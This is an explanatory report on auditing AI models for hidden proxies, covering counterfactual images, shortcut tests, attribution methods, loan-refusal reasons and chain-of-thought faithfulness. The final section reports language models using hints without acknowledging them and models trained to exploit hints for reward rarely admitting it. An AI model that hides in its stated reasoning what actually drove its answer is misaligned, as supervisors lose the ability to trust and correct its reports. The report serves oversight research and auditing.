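The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists compared these versions with each other. Comparing either one with the original would have been riskier, because the generator might add the same blemish to every image it makes. The dermatologists worked independently and didn't know which version was which. They judged which looked more like melanoma, then described any differences in their own words, for hundreds of pairs per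 classifier.

The most common difference between paired images was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But many pairs differed in the surrounding skin. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a difference in the pinkness of the skin in 42% of pairs. Hair and skin texture also affected some classifiers. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it consistently appeared in the malignant version. The generators could not separate darker skin from dimmer lighting, so the audit doesn't establish which one the classifiers responded to. Either would be a concern, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

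DeGrave and colleagues then checked the finding about pinkness in a simpler way, by using a formula to shift the colour of 20,260 images and running the classifiers again. The classifier DeepDerm gave pinker images melanoma scores up to 0.17 lower, while the app Scanoma gave them higher scores. Both changes were in the same direction as in the generated pairs. A clinic that changed its lighting could therefore get different diagnoses for the same lesions.

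They couldn't check most of the other differences this way, because no reliable tool could add a feature such as an irregular pigment network without changing anything else. The dermatologists may also have overlooked patterns that affect a classifier's decisions but have no medical name. A proxy that is rare in the photographs, such as a sticking plaster, would be unlikely to appear in the generated pairs.

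Other researchers are trying to make such images without training a separate generator. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) presents a method that uses only the classifier, but its developers have yet to test whether clinicians find the images useful.

### Auditing models with known targets

This kind of audit can also be wrong. One way to check is to test it on classifiers trained to look for something known. Rahman and colleagues did this with their own image generator, which had seven settings, one for each feature on a melanoma checklist. Turning up a setting was supposed to add that feature without changing the rest of the image.

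The generator often changed other features as well. When the researchers increased pigmentation, a separate model measured an increase of 3.2 standard deviations in pigmentation and 7.2 in the blue-white veil over the lesion. This is again the problem of connected inputs, since the features often occur together in real lesions and the generator had probably learned to draw them together.

The audit nevertheless identified the right feature for all 16 classifiers that the researchers had trained to detect a single feature. They had matched the training images so that the other six features differed very little. An earlier test had failed because they hadn't matched the images this way. In that test, a classifier meant to detect the veil had learned other features that accompanied it, so the audit's "wrong" answer described the classifier fairly.

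More worryingly, the audit also found a statistically significant response in 13% of its tests on 18 classifiers trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses. These classifiers had no real link between image and disease to learn, yet one of the audit's rules would have accepted 4 of the 18 as pigmentation detectors. A neural network's output can shift whenever the image changes, so a significant shift is weak evidence that a feature matters to the diagnosis.

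Comparing the size of the shifts works better. Melanoma classifiers responded about four times as strongly to pigmentation as classifiers trained with shuffled labels did, and the response appeared in all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset and all 6 trained on another. This supports DeGrave and colleagues' main finding. A supervisor who receives an audit based on generated images should ask whether the auditors also tested models trained with shuffled labels.

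### Varying how well a model can tell a patient's age

It is difficult to edit an X-ray to change the patient's apparent age, and age may be relevant to the diagnosis. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) changed the model instead of the image.

Researchers trained a network to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and gave it a second task of predicting the patient's age. They trained 125 versions, encouraging some to keep information about age and discouraging others from doing so. The versions' average error in predicting age ranged from roughly 6 to 14 years. The researchers then measured how unfair each version was, meaning how much its error rates varied with patients' age. If the versions that encode age better are also more unfair, the network is probably using age as a shortcut.

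They repeated the test on data they had altered to strengthen or remove the link between age and effusion, and on a model that identifies acne.

| Condition and training data | Average age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between encoding age and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Effusion, link strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
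| Effusion, link removed | About 0 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 (not significant) |

The method detected the shortcut that the researchers had strengthened and found none where they had removed the link. It also showed that a network can contain information about a patient's age without using it as a shortcut. Among versions that predicted age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when the link was absent and 47% when it was strong. An auditor who checked only whether the network could predict age would have missed this difference.

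The acne model was very unfair to older patients, but Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut wasn't the cause. They drew opposite conclusions from two similar correlations because the one for acne (0.18) narrowly missed statistical significance and the original one for effusion (0.22) reached it.

The result for enlarged hearts was more useful. Unfairness between Black and white patients rose with how well the network encoded race (correlation 0.47). Some versions of the network that encoded race less were fairer and just as accurate, so the developer could use one of them.

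Few supervisors could run this test themselves, because it requires the training data and enough computing power to train the model many times. It also assesses a training method more than any single finished model. *SHORTKIT-ML* later combined several shortcut detection methods in one framework, including checks for encoded attributes and unfairness.

### Medical questions without their images

For a language model that answers questions about images, supervisors can remove the real cause by leaving out the image. When Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with 743 quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in *The Illusion of Readiness*, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6%. On 1,141 questions from *JAMA*, it fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%.

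A written case history can be enough for a diagnosis, so these scores don't prove that anything is wrong. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without them because it usually refused to answer, as one would want a medical model to do.

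To find the cue, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20.0%, exactly what guessing would give. With images it rose to 90.9%, presumably because the new options were easy to rule out. The model had evidently been getting help from the original sets of options, perhaps because it had seen similar questions in training. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a tidier way to locate such cues, which is to ask every question four ways: in full, without the image, without the question text, and with only the options.

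A model that can answer a question correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. GPT-5 did much better with images, so it was using at least some of them. Swapping the image is a more direct test. For 40 questions, the researchers substituted an image that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so it often failed to switch to the newly correct option. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

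In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues repeated the removal test on GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six sets of questions. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. A supervisor who announces that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how well the model can do without it. In a separate test with 200 questions about missing images, the leading models confidently described images they had not been given more than 60% of the time on average.

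The questions themselves can contain strong cues. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This doesn't prove that the other models used the same cues. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) used similar training to separate cues from knowledge. A text-only model gained 17.9 percentage points on a set of questions written from templates, but learned little from MMMU, a set of college-level questions. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, so it was probably relying more on general knowledge there.

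An obvious fix is to delete every question that a model can answer without its image. Asadi and colleagues deleted those that any of three models got right without the image, which left 240 of 1,042 questions in a set about microscope images. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 61.5% on the full set and 15.4% on the remaining questions.

That figure greatly understates what the model can see. With five options, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 49% of questions, so luck alone could remove about half the set. GPT-5.1 had also already got the remaining questions wrong once, which helps explain a score below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers say the scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

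### Replacing the correct option

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models depend on seeing a familiar answer. The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions based on the US medical licensing exam and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Since the patient's case was unchanged, the researchers argued that a model that reasoned its way to an answer should do equally well on both versions.

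All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before answering, fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't trained to reason in this way, fell from 55 to 29.

These drops probably overstate the reliance on familiar answers, because the altered questions are harder. Test-takers have to be confident that three plausible options are all wrong, whereas in the original version they only had to choose the best one. Good doctors might also lose marks, but Bedi and colleagues didn't test any. The difference between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama is more informative, since both faced the same increase in difficulty.

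In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal made a related change in *From Small to Large*, using 14 models including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They withheld the options and had another language model grade the written answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Lucky guesses explain only a little of this drop. If a model answered about 76% of the questions correctly without guessing, and guessed among four options on the others, it would score 82.3%. The rest of the drop could come from strict grading, or from models recognising answers that they can't recall unaided.

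Memorisation doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed the models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four, which suggests that they had seen many of the questions before. But their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct.

Changing the names in a text is a cleaner test of familiarity, because it shouldn't make the reasoning harder. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the people, places and other entities in documents with fictitious ones and asked nine models questions answerable from the documents. All nine did significantly worse with the fictitious versions on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, but only three did on those whose answers stayed the same.

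## Measuring which inputs a decision relied on

An intervention test can expose a proxy only if somebody thinks to change it. Attribution methods score every input by how much it contributed to a decision, so in principle they could reveal a proxy nobody had suspected. For example, a supervisor checking a pneumonia diagnosis might find the highest scores on the hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray. Attribution scores are probably among the "interpretability measures" that SR 26-2 accepts, and US lenders already use them to explain refusals, but the evidence that they reveal unsuspected proxies is weak.

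### Saliency maps and LIME

A saliency map displays the scores as a picture, usually with the brightest pixels scoring highest. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

Here *x* is the image and *S* is the model's score for a diagnosis. The gradient is how quickly the score changes when each pixel changes slightly.

Small changes can be misleading. If a model is already certain of pneumonia because of the marker, making one pixel of the marker slightly darker may not affect the score at all, so the gradient there is close to zero. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image *x′*, often plain black, to the real one:

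*E*(*x*) = (*x* − *x′*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x* d*α*

The pixels' scores then add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. With a black baseline, though, any black pixel scores zero regardless of how the model uses it, because *x* − *x′* is zero there.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the model's internals. To explain one decision, the software makes many copies of the input, each with a random selection of words or image patches removed, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores. They describe the model's behaviour near that input and may not hold for other inputs.

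### Shapley values by hand

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In attribution, the inputs are the team and the prediction is the winnings. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when it joins the inputs already known, over every possible order of joining:

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

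*n* is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out input *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the inputs in *S* match the applicant's and the others are unknown. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. Two inputs have two possible orders, so each order has a weight of ½.

Suppose a lending model has two yes-or-no inputs. One is whether the applicant has heavy debts, which cause defaults. The other is whether the application came through a certain broker, which is a proxy, because this broker happens to attract people with heavy debts. Of 100 past applicants, 40 had heavy debts and used the broker, 10 only had heavy debts, 10 only used the broker, and 40 did neither. The model ignores debts. It predicts a 25% risk of default for the broker's customers and 5% for everyone else. (These figures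 are invented.)

An applicant with heavy debts who used the broker gets a prediction of 25%. The average prediction is 15%, so the two inputs together account for the difference of 10 percentage points.

The average prediction when only the debts are known is difficult to work out, because someone has to choose how to fill in whether the applicant used the broker. One option is to draw that value from all applicants. Half of them used the broker, so the average prediction is 15%. The other option is to draw it only from the 50 applicants who also had heavy debts. Of these, 40 used the broker, so the average is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 5% = 21%.

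| | Drawing from all applicants | Drawing from applicants with the same known inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 15% | 15% |
| Only debts known | 15% | 21% |
| Only broker known | 25% | 25% |
| Both known | 25% | 25% |
| **Share for debts** | ½(15 − 15) + ½(25 − 25) = **0** | ½(21 − 15) + ½(25 − 25) = **3** |
| **Share for broker** | ½(25 − 15) + ½(25 − 15) = **10** | ½(25 − 15) + ½(25 − 21) = **7** |

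The right-hand column gives debts 3 of the 10 points, although the model never uses them. The same method would give the broker 3 points in a sound model that used only debts. If everyone with heavy debts used the broker and nobody else did, the method would give each input 5 points for either model, and a supervisor couldn't tell the two models apart.

A supervisor who wants to know what a decision was based on should therefore ask for the version that draws from all applicants. It amounts to an average over many intervention tests, and it never credits an input that the model ignores. But like those tests, it sometimes runs the model on applicants who couldn't exist.

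Calculating Shapley values exactly quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The pneumonia model's 46 features can form about 70 trillion sets, so tools such as SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) only approximate the values.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

US law requires lenders to do something very similar to attribution. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender to state the "principal reason(s)" and rules out vague ones, such as failing to reach a qualifying score.

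The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender discloses to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender has to disclose a principal reason even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear, as it might be with the age of the applicant's car. The rule would therefore require a lender whose model relied on the broker to say so. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted, so the applicant may not learn that it was a proxy.

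The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, which is 90 in this invented example. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

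| | Debts | Credit history | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 50 | 22 | 107 |
| Average just above the pass mark | 32 | 38 | 24 | 94 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 15 | **20** | 12 | 47 |
| Shortfall against those just above | 12 | 8 | **14** | 34 |

One method gives credit history as the applicant's main problem, and the other gives years in the job. Both answers are correct, but to different questions. One explains why the applicant scored below a typical applicant, and the other why they scored below someone who barely passed. The second is probably more useful to someone hoping to succeed next time.

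When a score is a simple sum of points, these shortfalls equal its Shapley values with the sign reversed, as long as missing inputs are drawn from the same comparison group. Lenders that use Shapley values with more complex models are therefore extending an old practice. Zest AI, which sells lending software, argued in American Banker that Shapley values identify the principal reasons accurately each time, whereas other methods change the data and explain situations that would never occur. Shapley values can also explain such situations when missing inputs are drawn from all applicants.

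On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its two circulars on how the rule applies to AI, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders have to give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, as Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) reported. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB added that lenders couldn't rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons didn't match the real ones.

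The withdrawals didn't change the regulation itself. The bureau did amend it, effective 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the duty to give reasons. One of them removed the "effects test", which covered neutral-looking criteria that disproportionately harm a protected group. Lenders now have less legal incentive to look for proxies for race. However, the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can be proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

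Some states are adding their own requirements. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan. Even a complete list might not show customers which data mattered.

### Do the tools agree?

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers to test explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source tools including LIME and SHAP. They built four credit card models, ranging from a logistic regression with more than 40 inputs to a neural network with several hundred. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that some tools reliably identified inputs that mattered for regulatory purposes, even in complex models. No tool was best at every task,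 so users had to choose one that suited the model and the question.

The tools didn't always give the same results. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) write in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that reasonable descriptions of the same model may differ. They asked the companies which inputs did most to cause disparities between demographic groups, and how to reduce those disparities. In two responses, the companies recommended dropping the worst inputs, but they differed on which ones and how many.

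Dropping those inputs barely improved fairness and made the models much less accurate. Automated tools that generated a range of alternative models did considerably better, probably because they took more inputs into account. Deleting an input can shift its influence to related ones, as with missed payments in the default model, so even a correct list of the inputs a model relies on isn't enough to show how to fix it.

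Agreement between tools is limited evidence that they are right, because they can make the same mistake. A stronger test is to try the tools on a model when researchers already know which inputs its decisions rely on.

### Sorting thousands of maps

Attribution maps are usually examined one at a time, and a supervisor could look at 50 of them without meeting a proxy that appears in 1% of the images. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, had a computer sort the maps first. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, works as follows:

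1. Compute an attribution map for every image of a class, such as horses. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's score and divides it among the parts of the network, layer by layer, back to the pixels.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, so that the computer compares where the high scores are and ignores fine detail.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, forming a network of links.
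4. Look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The computer does this by calculating the eigenvalues of the matrix *L* = *D* − *A*, where *A* records the links and *D* is a diagonal matrix with each map's total. Four completely separate groups would give exactly four eigenvalues of zero. In practice, several small eigenvalues followed by a clear jump suggest how many groups there are.
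5. Have a person look at examples from each group and work out what the model is responding to.

An older image classifier's horse maps fell into four groups. The high scores were on horses and riders in one group, and on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding in another. In the other two, they were on a photographer's tag at the edge of the picture, which appeared in a different place in upright and wide photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset carried this tag. The researchers confirmed the tag's effect with an intervention test. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier identified a horse.

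Nobody had to suspect the tag beforehand, and a person had to inspect only a few groups. However, the proxy must be common enough to form a group and appear in roughly the same places. A scanner that makes the whole image slightly sharper may leave no such pattern. The person must also recognise the proxy once the computer has grouped the maps.

Models trained without labels compute how similar two images are, and that similarity can be traced to the inputs even though there is no score for a class such as "horse". *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann et al., 2025) attributes the similarity to pairs of features, one from each image. For a medical model comparing chest X-rays, much of the similarity came from text printed on the images.

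### Maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map that neatly outlines a bird may not show why a model identified one, because an edge detector, which draws outlines without using any trained model, can produce a very similar picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether such maps depended on what a network had learned.

One way to test a map of the inputs a trained network relied on is to replace the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely.

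| Method | Result of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed |
| GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer | Map changed |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM, which combines the previous two | Almost no change |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient multiplied by input | Map still resembled the original, but its positive and negative scores no longer matched |

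In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

Multiplying the gradient by the input helps explain why some maps kept their shape. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have a value of zero, so their scores are zero for any network. The digit's shape therefore stays visible in the map even if the gradients are random.

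Later studies were more encouraging. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights, including a version of SHAP for neural networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. When a picture contains only one object, maps for very different networks may all highlight it. Guided backpropagation passed when tested on pictures built with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

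The second reply is a good reason not to rank methods by the 2018 results alone. But it doesn't make a map from a single-object photograph more informative, and supervisors often have only such photographs. A map can also pass the check by changing with the weights and still highlight the wrong feature.

### Planting a proxy

Researchers can measure whether attribution finds a proxy by training a model to use one. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) describes a test at Google on a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers inserted two invented words, "zeroa" and "onea", into some of the training reviews. When both appeared, their order determined the label, whatever the review said. The trained model classified 100% of such reviews correctly, while a model trained on the original reviews did no better than chance, so the first model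 must have used the invented words.

The researchers then checked how many of the top-scoring words were the planted ones.

| Method | Share of top-scoring words that were planted |
|---|---|
| Gradient (overall size) | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.31 |

The simplest method did best, but Filippova and Ebert caution that a method that works for one model may not work for another. Details such as how LIME blanks out a word also changed the results. Every method could easily find a single-word proxy. Pairs of words were harder to find, and the tests didn't cover more abstract proxies such as word overlap.

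This test covered only reviews that contained the planted words. A supervisor may not know which cases contain the proxy, or that there is one. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), tested this harder situation. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds from photographs. In each dataset, they had marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

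To confirm that a network had learned the proxy, the researchers added it to images from other classes and counted how often the network changed its prediction to the class the proxy marked. They called a network flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every proxy. They compared attribution maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

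When an image contained the tag, the flawed networks' maps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between these maps and an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods. But maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks were slightly closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of flawed networks (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods.

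On images without the tag, three of the four methods produced different maps for flawed and normal networks, with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42, roughly the range the researchers classed as weak. But a supervisor would need a normal copy of the same network to notice the difference, and rarely has one.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. They warned only some participants about possible proxies. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

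| Explanation shown | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more hesitant about the flawed classifier, but only one group's median fell below the midpoint. That group had received a warning and saw scores for named concepts, which measure how much a prediction depends on a feature the user defined in advance. These scores could therefore expose the proxy only after someone had suggested it. Seeing influential training images made people equally doubtful about both classifiers, so it didn't help them choose between the two.

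*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may help detect unknown proxies and proposing a way to compare explanations. The weak similarity scores are compatible with that view, because the maps could contain information about the proxy that people can't find by looking. If so, statistical comparisons might detect the proxy better than human inspection.

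### Comparing the maps of three models

One such comparison is OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, designed for proxies that people can't see. A network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although doctors generally can't say how. To check whether a diagnostic model uses sex as a shortcut, an auditor needs attribution maps from three models:

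- the model under audit
- a model that predicts sex from the same kind of image
- a reference model for the same diagnosis, trained on data in which the disease is about equally common in men and women.

The auditor divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by importance, first within each image and then across the whole test set. This gives one ranking per model. The audited model and the sex model might rank regions similarly just because both depend on the same part of the body, so the auditor uses the reference model to remove what the diagnosis itself would explain:

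*ρ* = corr(*e*_audited, *e*_sex)

Here *e* is the part of a model's ranking that remains after regressing it on the reference model's ranking. A high *ρ* suggests that the audited model relies on many of the same inputs as the sex model, more than the diagnosis requires.

Achara and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays by training models to detect fluid around the lungs. In the training set, 99.5% of the images came from women with the condition or men without it. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how the researchers divided the images. It fell towards zero as they raised the share of images that broke this pattern to 40%. Similar tests gave correlations of 0.85 to 0.97 for photographs of faces, where gender was the proxy for blond hair, and 0.89 for brain scans.

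Checking only whether a network contains information about a patient's sex would have been far less useful, as Brown and colleagues had found with age. For one type of network, a simple classifier could predict sex from the internal values of the biased chest X-ray model with an AUROC of 0.924, and almost as well from those of the balanced model, with an AUROC of 0.909.

The researchers also used the maps to make the models rely less on the proxy, by giving less weight to the regions OSCAR had flagged. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four groups the models did worst on, such as blond men.

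| Task and network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% |
| Hair colour, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| Fluid around the lungs, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% |
| Fluid around the lungs, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% |

For the first network, moving the flagged regions to random places gave an average of 21.1%, so the improvement came from choosing the right regions. The chest X-ray results were much weaker. Achara and colleagues suggest this is because fluid doesn't always appear in the same place and the signs of sex may be spread across the image.

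OSCAR requires roughly aligned images, a record of each patient's sex, and enough data to train two more models. An auditor with those records could score men and women separately for each diagnosis, and doing so had already exposed the bias in these experiments. OSCAR's main contribution is to show where in the image the proxy may be. It would not have found the photographer's tag in the horse pictures unless somebody had already recorded which pictures had one.

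## Checking a model's written reasoning against what produced the answer

Attribution tools leave the supervisor to work out what a highlighted region means, while a language model's chain of thought gives reasons in words. The model generates those words as it does any other output, so they may not describe how it reached its answer. Researchers look for such cases by changing the question, deleting parts of the reasoning, and asking a second AI model to judge the text. These checks find a good deal of post-hoc reasoning, but they also raise many false alarms.

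### Reasoning that is valid but not faithful

Reasoning is valid if its steps are true and support the answer, and faithful if its steps reflect what produced the answer. In process supervision, graders check validity. Post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes to justify an answer it reached some other way, can be valid without being faithful.

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, a multiple-choice algebra question, and it wrongly chose E. When they asked again and added that they thought the answer was B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned their remark. B was correct, so someone grading the steps would have had no reason to object. If they had suggested a wrong answer, the model might have derived that instead.

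Reasoning can also be faithful without being valid, as when a model makes an arithmetic error and follows it to the wrong answer. Papers don't always distinguish the two. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning unfaithful if a step lacks support, even if the model relied on that step.

Post-hoc reasoning isn't always misleading. A doctor might recognise measles at a glance and afterwards list the signs that led to the diagnosis. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) warned that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and other reasoning can be unfaithful, although they thought post-hoc reasoning had more ways to be unfaithful.

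### The hint test

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with added cues that pointed towards a particular answer, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the cues in their explanations. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration for modern language models.

Most later studies use a version of the same test. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, carried it out like this:

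1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which the text acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues (2025) found that two leading reasoning models of the time usually didn't mention the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

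Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found much higher acknowledgement rates, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

How a study defines acknowledging a hint matters a great deal. Young scored the same 10,276 cases in two ways. One was to ask Claude Sonnet 4 whether the text showed that the answer depended on the hint. The other was to count any match for phrases such as "the professor said" as an acknowledgement and send only the remaining cases to three AI judges.

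| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
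| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

If a model mentions the professor but then argues for the same option as if it had reached it independently, the phrase search will count the reasoning as faithful, but Claude may not. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without the study's criteria for what counts as faithful.

A supervisor who reads only a model's final answer would learn much less about why the model gave it than one who also reads the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

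Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, but the supervisor here is worried about right ones. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, the usual test with harmful hints greatly overstates how often they mention a cue that leads to the correct answer.

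### Two objections to the test

A model may change its answer by chance, and if a hint pointed to the new answer, testers would wrongly attribute the change to the hint. Angdembay and colleagues collected 185 cases in which Llama had given a wrong answer, switched to the correct one after a hint, and not mentioned the hint. When they asked the same questions again without the hint, the model got 59% of them right, so many of the switches might have happened without it. Testers can reduce this problem by asking the original question several times, as with other intervention tests. Young instead used a setting that makes a model's answers more repeatable.

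The other objection is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, as Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* According to Angdembay and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava showed that an unmentioned hint can still influence the answer through the written steps. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for an argument for option C, find a good one and choose C because of it. The written argument produced the answer, and the text omits only why the model looked for it.

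This is a reasonable defence of the text as a record of the later steps. But a supervisor also wants to know whether the model would have argued for D if the professor had preferred D, and the text doesn't show that.

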